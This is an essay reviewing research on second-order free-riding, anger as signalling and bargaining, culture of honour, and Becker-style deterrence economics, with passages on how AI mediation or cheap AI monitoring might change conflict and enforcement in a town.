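A group may benefit from punishment even though each member would rather leave it to someone else. This is the *second-order free-rider problem*. A second-order free-rider contributes to the common effort but does not help punish people who don't contribute.

Suppose that beating a deserter persuades him to fight next time, and that his help brings 300 warriors 30 more cattle (the numbers are invented). Each warrior's share is a tenth of a cow. If one man does the beating, and the risk of an injury or a grudge is as bad for him as losing a cow, he ends up nine tenths of a cow worse off, while everyone else gains a tenth. In a band of 20, his share of the 30 cattle would be a cow and a half, so he would end up half a cow better off.

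In *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, Boyd and Richerson use a similar example of 300 people in a battle. They cite an estimate that the problem can become serious in warfare once a group has about three dozen members. If foragers regularly cooperated in large groups, as Boyd and Richerson argue, people have faced this problem for a long time. At a site in Colorado, hunters drove about 200 bison into a ravine some 8,500 years ago. Archaeologists estimate from the amount of meat that around 150 people took part.

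Each punisher loses less when a group shares the work. If 20 age-mates beat the deserter together, each loses a twentieth of a cow and gains a tenth. But a man who stays at home still gains his tenth and loses nothing, so each man is tempted to leave the beating to the others. *Choosy Moral Punishers* mentions an experiment that found this sort of temptation among bystanders, who were less likely to punish a wrongdoer when they knew that another bystander could do it.

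One solution is to punish people who fail to punish. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, looked for signs of this among the Turkana. She told adults stories about an imaginary warrior who sees another man act like a coward on a raid. In some versions the warrior punishes the coward, and in others he does nothing, punishes too severely or punishes an innocent man. She asked whether the warrior had done wrong, and whether people would criticise him, punish him or refuse to help him.

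Her participants disapproved much more of the warrior who did nothing than of the one who punished the coward appropriately. They disapproved even more of excessive punishment and of punishing the innocent. They were also more likely to condemn a man who punished without consulting others or without belonging to the group responsible for punishing. They considered retaliation worse if the punishment had been deserved. Rules like these could limit the retaliation and antisocial punishment that undermined cooperation in some public goods games.

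What people say about a story may differ from what they do. Mathew heard of no real case in which the Turkana had directly sanctioned someone for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures may be rare or hard to detect, or that milder consequences may be enough. They could be enough in the invented example, because staying at home saves each age-mate only a twentieth of a cow, and losing a little goodwill might outweigh that.

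*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) argues that even modest punishment can sustain a good deal of cooperation, so the burden on punishers may be a smaller problem than standard models imply. Fitouchi and Singh suggest that leaders can lose less by punishing, because they have allies and people are less likely to retaliate against them. Among the Kiowa, most of those who punished on others' behalf had high status. A reputation for fairness may also make up for some of what punishers lose.

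Groups can also pay people to punish, but this can reduce cooperation. In the experiments reported in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), people contributed less after being punished by someone who had earned money from it. The payment seems to have made the punishment a less convincing sign that they had broken a shared norm. Groups did not anticipate this, and rewarded severe punishment that left them worse off.

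Solving the problem does not guarantee that the punishment is worthwhile. Boyd and Richerson point out that people can punish someone for wearing the wrong clothes just as easily as for deserting. If everyone expects trouble for failing to join in, a harmful rule may last as long as a useful one. An AI would therefore have to look at what a community punishes, as well as whether its members are willing to punish.

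### Rules and relationships

Fitouchi and Singh think that punishment in small-scale societies mostly serves to restore relationships, and that it may enforce norms only incidentally. As evidence, they note that people are more lenient with relatives. The Mentawai demand payment less often within a clan, and Kiowa blood relatives were more likely to let a wrong pass without punishment or compensation. Fitouchi and Singh argue that the relationship should not matter if the aim were to uphold a rule. But people may simply dislike hurting their relatives. And a Mentawai man who expects to pay a penalty on top of replacing a stolen pig has a reason not to steal one, whatever the victim's aim in demanding payment.

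Punishment probably serves both purposes, and the balance between them depends on the offence. When an offence threatens everybody, as desertion or a ruined hunt does, people often punish it together. When it harms one family, as the theft of a pig does, that family usually has to press its own claim, while others try to prevent a fight and arrange a settlement. Most quarrels in a modern town, including disputes over deposits, are more like the second kind.

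In these private disputes, the possibility of revenge gives offenders a reason to settle. Nuer adulterers paid cattle partly to remove the risk that the husband would attack them. The Mentawai tell a story about clansmen who shot a man's pig, refused to pay for it, and told him to come and collect payment with a machete and a spear. He killed two of them and fled. An AI that could calm the owner might have saved two lives, but if it calmed every owner of a stolen pig, mediators would have little leverage to get offenders to pay.

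People can also apply this pressure without violence. An Enga man who keeps causing trouble finds that fewer people will help him pay compensation for it. But this depends on his neighbours hearing about what he did and holding it against him.

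## What do anger and punishment tell other people?

A neighbour who stops greeting a greedy landlord does him very little harm, but other people see it and learn what she thinks of greed and perhaps how she would treat them. If they trust her more as a result, her coldness is useful even if the landlord never notices it.

### When an act is believable

Anyone can claim to be trustworthy, so the claim proves little. A *costly signal* is an act that is believable because someone who lacked the quality it advertises would not benefit from performing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trustworthy person loses 1 unit by performing an act, an untrustworthy person loses 5, and either gains 3 from other people's trust. The trustworthy person gains 2 overall, while the untrustworthy one would lose 2 and so doesn't perform the act. Observers are therefore right to trust whoever does.

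The signal works only if the value of being trusted lies between the two costs. If the act cost everyone 1, everyone would perform it and observers would learn nothing. The same would happen if trust were worth 6, because untrustworthy people would then perform the act even at a cost of 5.

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, argue that punishing wrongdoers can signal that the punisher is trustworthy. Trustworthy people have more friends, who protect them from retaliation and may join in the punishment. Trustworthy people also gain more from preventing harm to others, for instance when a grateful victim repays them. So they are more likely than people who exploit others to lose little by punishing.

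Suppose there are 100 trustworthy people and 100 exploitative ones. A partner gains 1 by dealing with a trustworthy person and loses 2 by dealing with an exploitative one, so dealing with all 200 would lose the partner 100. If 40 of the trustworthy people and 10 of the exploitative ones lose little by punishing, and only these 50 punish, then dealing only with punishers would gain the partner 40 − 20 = 20. These values are in the range that Jordan and colleagues used in their simulations.

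Now suppose people can also help victims, and that helping is cheap for 80 of the trustworthy people and 10 of the exploitative ones.

| What people did | Trustworthy | Exploitative | Gain from dealing with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punished only | 8 | 9 | −10 |
| Helped only | 48 | 9 | 30 |
| Both | 32 | 1 | 30 |
| Neither | 12 | 81 | −150 |

People who punish without helping are no longer worth relying on, because their failure to help counts against them more than the punishment counts for them. Helpers are worth relying on whether or not they punish. Punishing therefore no longer improves anyone's reputation, and people who punished only for their reputation will stop.

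Jordan and colleagues tested this online. Some participants could pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share money with someone else. Another person then decided how much money to entrust to each of these participants. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the recipient chose how much to return.

| | Punishing was the only option | Helping was also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Share who punished | 41% | 30% |
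| Extra trust placed in punishers | 16 points | 4 points |
| Extra money punishers returned | 8 points | none |

When people could show they were trustworthy only by punishing, those who punished were more trustworthy than those who didn't. When they could also help, 82% did so. Partners entrusted 37 percentage points more to helpers than to people who didn't help, and helpers returned 22 points more. Outside the laboratory people can usually find a way to help, so punishing may tell others little about them that they don't already know.

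### An audience for punishment

The psychologists Eric Pedersen, William McAuliffe and Michael McCullough doubt that disinterested bystanders punish at all. They think the games usually used to study punishment hint that participants ought to punish, so in 2018 they reported five experiments designed to avoid that hint. People whom a stranger had insulted became angry and punished him. People who saw a stranger insult their friend did the same to a lesser degree. But people who saw one stranger insult another became only slightly angry and generally did nothing. Bystanders punished on a stranger's behalf in only one of the five experiments, perhaps to keep other bystanders from thinking badly of them.

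These results fit the signalling account fairly well, since people who punish to impress others have little reason to do it when nobody is watching. They fit less well with the idea that bystanders simply want to uphold norms. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* offers another explanation for why some bystanders punish anonymously in games. People evolved in small communities, where a man who mistreated someone else might well mistreat them next, so they may punish him to protect themselves.

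Punishers may also be signalling strength. *Both Loved and Feared* reports that people see third-party punishers as both formidable and likeable, but suggests that only dominant people may get these benefits. A frail tenant who confronts the landlord may just get hurt. If that suggestion is right, a town that judged trustworthiness by who punishes would overlook many trustworthy people who were too weak to punish.

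### Threats that need a temper

Anger can also make a threat believable. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank imagined a thief who covets a $200 briefcase. The owner would lose $300 in earnings by taking him to court, so if the owner is rational, the thief can steal it and expect no trouble. But if the owner is likely to lose his temper and sue anyway, the thief had better leave the briefcase alone, and the owner never has to sue. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made a similar argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). In this view, anger is a *commitment device*, which binds people in advance to an act they would otherwise abandon when the time came.

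In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) tested the idea in an experiment. In one version of their game, the first player can either share, which leaves her with $7 and the second player with $13, or grab $17 and leave him $3. If she grabs, he can accept the $3 or punish her, in which case both get nothing. A player who cared only about money would always accept.

Dufwenberg and colleagues assume that people get angry when events disappoint their expectations. In their model, the second player's satisfaction is

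own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money

Frustration is the gap between what he expected and the most he can still get, and θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to reduce her payoff. If he expected $13 and she grabs, he can get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected her to grab, he isn't frustrated and takes the $3.

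Making a threat can therefore make it credible. If he warns her that he will punish a grab, and thinks she believes him, he starts to expect the $13. A grab would then make him angry enough to carry out the threat.

The experiment had 294 participants, and in half of the sessions the second player could send messages. When he could send one before the first player moved, she shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% of the time after any other message. If she grabbed anyway, he punished her 43% of the time after a threat and 18% otherwise, so most ignored threats were not carried out. Because players chose whether to threaten, the angrier ones may have done so more often, but the link between threats and punishment also held in an analysis that controlled for differences between individual players.

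Allowing messages increased the two players' combined earnings by $1.05 a game. Sharing and accepting both divide the same $20, so the whole gain came from fewer games ending in punishment. But the second player gained while the first lost. In every version of the game, "sharing" gave the second player more than half the money, so his threats protected an advantage as much as they enforced fairness.

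An AI that calmed the second player would take away his protection, but perhaps not immediately. Deterrence depends on what other people believe about his temper, and they might keep believing he had one until someone tested him.

### Anger as bargaining

The psychologists Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2009) proposed that anger evolved to bargain for better treatment. *Anger*, a summary from the Center for Evolutionary Psychology (CEP), explains their theory with the example of a ruined silk scarf. You would probably feel little anger if a man used your scarf as a tourniquet to save his child, but you would feel much more if he used it to wipe ketchup off his face because the napkins were out of reach.

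The theory assumes that each person gives other people's welfare some weight, w, relative to their own. A man will spare you a loss if w times your loss is greater than what he would gain by causing it. Suppose he ruins your $40 scarf to avoid reaching for a napkin, and avoiding that effort is worth 10 cents to him. This shows that his w is below 0.10/40, so a dollar of your money matters less to him than a quarter of a cent of his own. If he ruined the scarf to save a child, he could still value your welfare as highly as his own, because saving the child is worth far more than the scarf. On this view, anger is a response to the low weight and pushes him to raise it.

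This implies that, for the same harm, people should be less angry when the offender gains more from it. Theories that explain anger by a desire for equality predict the opposite. Sell and his colleagues found the predicted pattern in the United States, Australia, Turkey, Romania and India, and among the Shuar of Ecuador. Righi and Silva Júnior (2025), in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, repeated the study with 225 people in Brazil and got much the same results. The Brazilian participants reported how angry they would be in imagined situations, and they may behave differently in a real quarrel.

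The theory also implies that people with more bargaining power should get angry more easily. CEP reports that stronger men and more attractive women are more prone to anger, feel entitled to better treatment and win more of their conflicts. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* adds that the American evidence comes from students, who reported their own success in conflicts. It also cites a study of Aka hunter-gatherers in which stronger people had a reputation among their peers for being angrier. These findings don't show that anger evolved for bargaining, because strong men may have learned that people give in when they shout.

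CEP says its findings undermine theories that attribute anger mainly to frustration, but Dufwenberg and colleagues base their whole model on frustration. Their experiment doesn't decide between the two accounts, because a player who grabs after a clear warning both upsets an expectation and shows how little she cares about the other player.

Feeling angry can also make people worse at bargaining. *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining* distinguishes showing anger, which tends to win concessions, from feeling it, which led to worse outcomes in its experiments. Participants who reappraised the situation, thinking about it differently to change how they felt, became less angry and bargained more fairly. So an AI that calmed the Thames Town tenant might help him negotiate, provided the landlord didn't mistake his calm for indifference.

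If the bargaining theory is right, people's anger depends on their power as well as on how badly they were wronged. A strong tenant may be furious over 100 yuan while a frail one stays quiet about 1,000. An AI that used anger to measure how badly people had been treated would give more help to the strong tenant, even though the frail one needs it more.

### What changes when the punisher is paid?

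Modern towns pay people to enforce rules, but Alam and Rai found that paying punishers can make others less cooperative. In their game, one participant had $20 and could keep it all or give half to another. A third participant could then take $5 or $10 from the first. Some punishers received a bonus for taking money, and the first participant knew whether theirs did.

In the first experiment, which had a single round, about 58% of people shared when there was no punisher, 59% when the punisher was unpaid, and only 49% when the punisher was paid. The participants chose before anyone could punish them, so the drop must have come from what they expected.

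The second experiment had 12 rounds, and real punishers punished more when they received the bonus. They punished 72% of people who kept everything, up from 51% when they were unpaid, but also 23% of people who had shared, up from 8%. Each punishment took away $10, so keeping the money would have earned $5.10 more than sharing when punishers were paid, and $5.70 more when they weren't. People who cared only about money should therefore have shared slightly more with paid punishers. Instead, sharing fell with paid punishers and held steady with unpaid ones.

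In their third experiment, Alam and Rai gave participants eight rounds to learn that sharing was safe. They replaced the punisher with a program that always took $10 from those who kept everything and took nothing from those who shared. Participants still believed that they were facing a paid or an unpaid punisher. They ended each round with $10 whether or not they shared, and sharing gave the other person $10 as well. Sharing increased in both groups over the eight rounds, but the gap between them didn't close.

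In the fourth experiment, some participants learned at the start that the punisher could take money only from people who kept everything. This increased sharing, and did so much more when the punisher was paid, so most of the gap between paid and unpaid punishers disappeared. The rule both removed the risk of unfair punishment and made clear what the punishment was for, and Alam and Rai cannot say which mattered more.

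Across the four experiments, 3,099 people made 12,395 decisions about sharing, and they were less likely to share when the punisher was paid. But when 399 recipients could choose their conditions, 42.5% picked a paid punisher, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Recipients who chose a paid punisher with the larger penalty could expect $4.73, compared with $5.84 with no punisher.

Paying punishers seems to have changed what people thought the game was about. In a separate study, 72% of those who imagined a paid punisher said the game's purpose was to maximise earnings, compared with 53% of those who imagined an unpaid one. Alam and Rai think their findings also apply to arrest quotas and private prisons, but a game with $20 at stake and American participants is weak evidence for that.

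If an AI replaced human enforcers, it would not be motivated by a bonus, but the company running it might keep part of every fine, and residents could suspect that the system was fining people for profit. The third experiment suggests that a good record might not be enough to remove that suspicion. A strict limit on whom the system could fine, which residents could check for themselves, looks more promising. But a landlord who received an automatic fine would learn nothing about what his neighbours thought of him. No participants in these experiments were told that the punisher was a machine, so a town would have to find out how its own residents reacted.

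### A reputation for hitting back

Aggressive signals can escalate a quarrel because each side responds to the other in kind. In *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict*, couples competed face to face, and the winner of each round chose how strong a blast of noise to give the other. In a follow-up study that replicated the main findings, partners matched each other's blasts closely, and the blasts were stronger when both showed negative emotion. A forced break before the winner chose reduced negative emotion and, when tempers were high, led to slightly weaker blasts.

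In a *culture of honour*, a man protects himself by being known for answering insults with violence. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied such a culture among white men in the American South. They traced it partly to settlers from herding regions, where thieves could take a man's animals overnight and the law was far away.

In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture*, Nisbett, Cohen and colleagues had an accomplice bump into male students at the University of Michigan and call each one an "asshole". Students from the North were relatively unaffected. According to Nisbett's summary in the University of Michigan's *Psychologist discusses cultures of honor, traditions of violence* (1997), southerners showed more anger and more physical signs of stress, and responded more aggressively to later affronts.

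The same sensitivity may get people killed. In their account of these experiments, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues note that about half of homicides with a known cause seem to start with an argument, often over something as small as an offensive comment. The University Record's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence* reports Nisbett's comparison of 101 mostly white small towns. After he accounted for poverty, murders among acquaintances were three times as common in the South as in the North, and twice as common in larger towns. Murders committed during other crimes, which usually involve strangers, were equally common in both regions.

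These figures are decades old, and the regions differ in more than their ideas about honour. But poverty or a general taste for violence should have increased both kinds of murder. The comparison also provides no evidence that southerners' readiness to retaliate protected them from being murdered by strangers.

A man may still be unable to give up his reputation by himself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each man in a mild town gets 10, but a lone man known for hitting back would get 12 because others give way to him. If everyone hits back, the fighting leaves each man with 6, while a lone mild man gets only 4 because people take advantage of him. Each man does better by hitting back whatever the others do, so they all end up with 6 instead of 10. An AI that calmed one man in the violent town would leave him with 4 instead of 6. If it calmed everyone, each would get 10, but the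 first man to regain his temper would get 12, like a lone hawk among doves.

Other people can also reward a reputation for retaliating. In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from job applicants who had supposedly killed someone in a conflict over honour. Companies in the South and West were more likely than northern ones to reply with understanding. A southerner who walked away from an insult might have avoided a killing, but his neighbours could have thought less of him than these employers thought of the killer.

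### Which signals would survive?

If people stopped using violence, they could still show that they were trustworthy by helping others. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* found that people spent more on helping and punishing when someone was watching, but the audience had a stronger effect on helping. Observers also preferred helpers as partners. *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* compared people who punish an offender with people who compensate the victim, in 24 studies with 21,296 participants. Those who compensated earned better reputations, and even participants who preferred to punish wanted partners who would compensate.

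People can also signal that they are trustworthy by acting without hesitation. A friend who helps right away seems more reliable than one who first works out what he might lose. As the title *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* indicates, punishing without hesitation doesn't have the same effect, perhaps because the punisher might just be hot-tempered.

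Bystanders who do nothing risk their reputation. In *Why we don't always punish*, 82% of participants preferred a partner who had compensated a victim. When a victim accepted an unfair offer, 73% of participants were happy to have the victim as a partner, but only 45% were happy to have a bystander who had accepted such an offer on someone else's behalf. An AI that kept bystanders out of every quarrel could make decent people look indifferent. Giving bystanders an easy way to help the victim would avoid this.

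But helping a victim doesn't deter the offender. If the neighbours make up the tenant's lost deposit, they show that they are generous, but the landlord still keeps the money. Generosity also doesn't show that a person will resist being cheated, whereas a reputation for anger does. Non-violent acts can show this too. A tenant who spends three evenings preparing a small claim shows that he minds being cheated, and a landlord who hears about it may treat the next tenant better.

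An AI assistant could weaken this signal by making it easy to send. If it can draft an indignant letter for anyone in a few seconds, a cheated tenant and one making a false claim will send the same letter, and the landlord will learn to ignore both. The landlord could still use evidence to tell them apart. An honest tenant can easily let an inspector look at the floor tiles, while one who broke them has good reason to refuse.

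## How much crime should a society prevent?

Some conflict behaviours are crimes. A tenant can legally send his landlord an indignant letter, but smashing the landlord's window is a crime, and few people would object if an AI prevented it. Whether the AI should try to prevent every such act is a harder question. Economists have studied a version of it since the 1960s, with police in place of the AI.

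### The price of catching people

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished. He answered that it should choose the amounts of policing and punishment that minimise its total loss:

total loss = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

Here O is the number of offences and D is the damage they do, meaning the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders. C is the cost of police and courts, which rises with the number of offences and with p, the share of offences that end in a conviction. The last term is the loss from punishment, where f is the loss each convicted offender suffers and b converts this into a loss for society as a whole. For a fine, b is about zero, because somebody else receives the money. For prison it is more than one, because the prisoner loses his freedom and taxpayers also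 pay the guards.

People commit fewer offences when conviction is more likely or punishment is more severe. More policing therefore reduces the damage from crime, but it also costs more. Society should stop adding police when another officer would cost more than the crimes that officer would prevent.

Suppose a town suffers 100 offences a year, each of which does 10 units of harm, and can add up to four steps of enforcement. (The numbers are invented, and the town uses only fines, so punishment itself costs it nothing.)

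| Steps | Offences | Harm | Total cost at 150 a step | Total cost at 30 a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 60 | 600 | 750 | 630 |
| 2 | 40 | 400 | 700 | 460 |
| 3 | 30 | 300 | 750 | 390 |
| 4 | 25 | 250 | 850 | 370 |

If each step costs 150, the town does best to take two, which leaves 40 offences. A third step would prevent ten more, worth 100 in total, but would cost 150. If AI monitoring cut the cost of each step to 30, even a fourth would be worth taking, because it would prevent five offences, worth 50 in total. The town would then have 25 offences.

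The town had put up with the 15 offences it has now got rid of because stopping them cost too much, not because it benefited from them. Becker makes the same point about the extreme case. If catching, convicting and punishing offenders cost nothing, and every offence did more harm than good, the best number of offences would be zero.

Becker's formula counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, which many people would find odd when the offender is a thief. It would presumably also count the satisfaction a man gets from revenge. On this accounting, the avenger gets something he really wants, so revenge is not an error, but it usually harms his victim more than it benefits him. Where the gain is larger than the harm, as when a driver speeds along an empty road to get his wife to hospital, the formula implies that it is better to leave the offender alone.

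The United States spends much less on enforcement than crime costs it. Doleac (2024), in *Why Crime Matters, and What to Do about It*, reports that American state and local governments spent about $274 billion on police, prisons and courts in 2021. One estimate she cites puts the cost of crime at $2.9 to $3.9 trillion a year, excluding the value of stolen goods, which theft transfers rather than destroys. Whether the country should spend more depends on how much crime the next dollar would prevent. How much to spend also depends on the offence. Doleac gives estimates of the cost to the victim of about $13.3 million for a murder and $700 for an ordinary theft, so a town should do much more to prevent a murder than a theft.

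### Do societies need lawbreakers?

Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, thought crime was useful. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), he called it "an integral part of all healthy societies".

Durkheim imagined a community of saints. Nobody there steals or kills, but faults that outsiders would overlook cause as much scandal as crimes do elsewhere, and the saints punish them as crimes. He concluded that no society can be free of crime, because people will always differ from one another, and a stricter society objects to smaller differences.

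Even if he was right, this is a poor reason to tolerate murder. People suffer far less in a town where the worst offence is rudeness, even if the rudeness scandalises them. But his argument is a reason to be wary of telling an AI to reduce whatever people condemn. The AI might prevent the assaults, then the insults, then the sarcastic remarks, and never finish, because the residents would keep finding new things to condemn.

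Durkheim also claimed that some social disorder accompanies any fall in crime well below its usual level. Recent American experience gives this little support. According to Doleac, violent and property crime fell almost continuously from the early 1990s until mid-2020. Homicides then jumped during the COVID-19 pandemic, a time of obvious disorder, and by late 2023 had returned to their earlier level in most places. *Does the cyclical nature of violence epidemics effect racial disparities in victimization?* (Roman, 2026) describes a rapid decline, using figures that run through 2025. A defender of Durkheim could find some kind of disorder in any period, but that would make the claim untestable.

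Durkheim's argument about moral change is stronger. Socrates was a criminal under Athenian law, and Durkheim thought the Athenians applied that law correctly when they condemned him. Yet Socrates' independence of thought prepared the way for a new morality that Athens needed. Medieval heretics similarly prepared the way for freedom of thought, which nobody could have established without first breaking the rules against it.

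A weakness of Becker's formula is that somebody has to estimate the harm an offence does. A medieval town that thought heretics endangered other people's souls would have rated heresy among the most harmful offences. If enforcement had been free, following the formula would have meant getting rid of every heretic.

Kazeev and Phan, who include lawfulness among their minimum standards for AI, point out that most lawbreaking is fraud, theft, bribery or intimidation rather than civil disobedience. People who commit these crimes benefit themselves by harming others. This is hard to dispute, and stealing a bicycle doesn't help anyone judge whether property law is just. But one dissenter like Socrates may matter more than a thousand thieves, so the rarity of civil disobedience doesn't settle how much crime a society should prevent.

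The two sides are mostly talking about different offences. Athens could have punished theft and still left Socrates alone. But people who ban an opinion usually believe it does real harm, as theft does. A town could protect all speech and all peaceful refusal, so that it wouldn't have to guess which heretics later generations will admire. Durkheim denied that he was defending crime. He compared it to pain, which is useful although nobody likes it.

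### Violence in place of law

The sociologist Donald Black argued in *Crime as Social Control* (1983) that much of what modern societies classify as crime is *self-help*, in which people pursue a grievance through violence or by destroying property. Many such crimes are neither protests nor attempts to profit. A man who beats up a business partner for cheating him breaks the law, but he believes he is punishing a criminal. Black rejected the common belief that law had largely replaced self-help in the West by the end of the Middle Ages.

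People who cannot use the law have a reason to seek redress themselves. A drug dealer, for example, cannot ask the police to recover his stolen stock. Even people with nothing to hide may expect little from reporting a crime. Doleac reports that in 2022 only about 32% of American victims of property crime went to the police. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funds work on criminal justice, notes that police often solve fewer than 15% of the property crimes they record. These figures suggest that where police solve so few recorded crimes, they solve fewer than one in 20 of all property crimes.

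*Youth Violence Crime or Self-Help?* (2009) applied Black's theory to young African-American men in poor parts of New York City, who doubted that the justice system could do much to stop the violence around them. Their doubt fits his claim that self-help survives where law is weak. *Murder in the Marketplace* used a language model to analyse coroners' accounts of fourteenth-century homicides, many of which began as business disputes that need not have turned violent. The study attributes market violence to weak institutions, which would explain why illegal markets are so violent today.

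But people without adequate law don't always turn to violence. Cooney used interviews to study how killers are treated, and found that people sometimes threatened or attacked them but most often avoided them. Violent self-help is also a poor substitute for a court. The victim decides who is guilty and how severe the punishment should be, and a victim too weak to use violence gets no redress.

Black's theory therefore explains why some people use violence, but it doesn't show that their communities benefit from it. It does give an AI a reason to be careful about the order in which it changes things. If an AI stopped cheated people from retaliating before they had anywhere else to take their complaints, it would mostly be protecting the cheats.

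### Killing to stay alive

Some people kill because they fear being killed. Newark, New Jersey, had 105 murders in 2006, almost twice as many as in 2000. At the national rate, it would have had 16. The number of shootings had hardly changed, but O'Flaherty and Sethi (2010), in *Peaceable Kingdoms and War Zones*, found that the shootings had become deadlier. Gunmen used larger-calibre weapons, fired more shots and aimed better. O'Flaherty and Sethi calculated that 77% of the rise in gun homicides between 2000 and 2007 came from gunshot wounds becoming more likely to be fatal.

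Their explanation starts from the fact that few people gain anything by killing, but most would rather kill than die. A man who thinks his opponent may shoot him has a reason to get a gun and shoot first. His opponent can reason the same way, so two people who both want peace may end up shooting at each other.

In their model, each person can go unarmed, carry an ordinary weapon or pay extra for a deadlier one. "Danger", written λ, is the chance that an unarmed person will die in a dispute. In their numerical example, death costs a person 20 units. Killing someone also has a cost, which depends on things like the killer's mood and the risk of prison, and which averages about 1 but varies from person to person. A person arms himself if his own cost of killing is below

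20λ / (2 − λ)

This limit is about 2 when λ is 0.18 and about 8.6 when λ is 0.60. The second limit is high enough that even people who would hate to kill anyone get a weapon, and their weapons add to the danger.

If the average cost of killing is 1.03, the model allows a fairly calm outcome in which λ is 0.18, about four people in five carry the ordinary weapon, and fewer than one in 20 carry the deadlier one. If the average falls to 1.02, perhaps because police solve slightly fewer murders, that outcome is no longer possible. Nearly everyone gets the deadlier weapon, and λ rises to 0.60. Restoring the average to 1.03 may not bring λ back down, because people who still expect it to be 0.60 will keep the deadlier weapon, which holds λ at that level.

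O'Flaherty and Sethi think something like this happened in Newark after the prosecutor's office fell into disarray, the police department weakened and the number of prisoners fell. They acknowledge having no direct evidence of the mechanism. Better guns could also have made shootings deadlier, and they speculate that by housing gang members together in one prison, New Jersey may have helped them find such guns. More recently, the economist Morgan Williams found that as firearms became easier to get, gun violence and police performance changed in ways consistent with pre-emptive killing.

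In *Homicide in black and white*, also from 2010, O'Flaherty and Sethi use the same idea to explain why black Americans are six times as likely as white Americans to be murdered. Even a small difference in how the justice system treats murders of black people could make disputes among them much more dangerous.

The model also suggests that murder can fall as suddenly as it rises. In early 2008, Newark went more than 40 days without a murder, the longest such period in its records. There is a strong case for treating pre-emptive killing as a defect, because most of the killers would have preferred that nobody got hurt. But to prevent it, an AI would have to reassure both sides at once, and each would have to know that the other felt safer. Reassuring only one of them might get him killed. O'Flaherty and Sethi warn that even a billboard reading "Stop the killing" could backfire by reminding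 people how much killing there is. Accurate warnings from an AI to residents about every local threat could have the same effect.

Violence can fall quickly, as it did in Baltimore after the city introduced *focused deterrence*, which concentrates police and social services on the few people thought to be behind most gang violence. *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* (Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that shootings and homicides in the first district to adopt it fell by about a third within 18 months, relative to comparable neighbourhoods. Total arrests stayed flat, although arrests for serious violence rose sharply. Citywide, the homicide rate fell by about 60% between 2022 and 2025 and was about 25% below what the trend in other large cities would have predicted. Less fear may have helped, but Kapustin and colleagues found several contributing causes and could not attribute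 most of the decline to any one.

### Certain or severe?

Under Becker's formula, it seems cheaper to catch few offenders and punish them harshly. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 50% chance of a $200 fine both cost an offender $100 on average, but the first needs only a fifth as many convictions. If offenders cared only about the average, a town would do best to catch almost nobody and impose enormous fines. Becker notes that England and other English-speaking countries tended towards rare but severe punishment in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

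He also knew of evidence that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his theory, this means they like risk. Later research supports the pattern. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and job opportunities, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the certainty of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Doleac likewise concludes that raising the chance of arrest deters more crime than longer or harsher sentences do.

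An offender may ignore a small risk. Tyler cites a suggestion that the chance of punishment has little effect below about 30%, so a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine might have no effect. *Deterrence*, a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, offers another explanation. People who get caught also face informal penalties such as censure, which may hurt as much after a short sentence as after a long one. If so, the risk of arrest deters people partly because their neighbours would disapprove.

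Severe punishment can also backfire. The economist George Stigler observed that if a thief will lose his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* reports no evidence that harsher prison conditions make prisoners less likely to reoffend, and some evidence that prison makes them more likely to. Durlauf and Nagin tentatively suggest that governments could reduce crime at no extra cost by shortening sentences and spending the savings on police.

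Researchers disagree more about how much deterrence achieves. Doleac considers policing and better detection technology cost-effective. Tyler calls deterrence an expensive way to achieve small gains, and cites a study in which differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. These views conflict less than they seem to. Most people don't steal even when they could get away with it, so their estimates of the risk explain little of their behaviour. More police may still deter the few who would steal if they could get away with it.

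Violence can rise sharply when police withdraw completely. Moskos, in *Police books, articles, and research*, quotes a 2022 study of a police strike in the Brazilian state of Ceará, during which homicides rose by 110% to 250%. Some killers may have taken advantage of the lower risk of arrest, while others may have been settling grievances or protecting themselves, so we can't tell from the strike which account of violence is right.

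### If nobody could get away with anything

Cheap AI monitoring could push the chance of detection close to 100%, and might also lead to milder punishments. Becker argued that better police technology reduces the need for severe penalties, and thought this might explain why punishments had become milder as policing improved.

A town would have to revise its penalties to get this benefit. If wardens catch one illegally parked car in 20, a $200 fine costs drivers an average of $10 per offence. If cameras detect every car, the average rises to $200, even though the law hasn't changed. Becker shows that when conviction is certain and costs nothing, the right fine equals the harm done, which for a badly parked car may be nearer $10.

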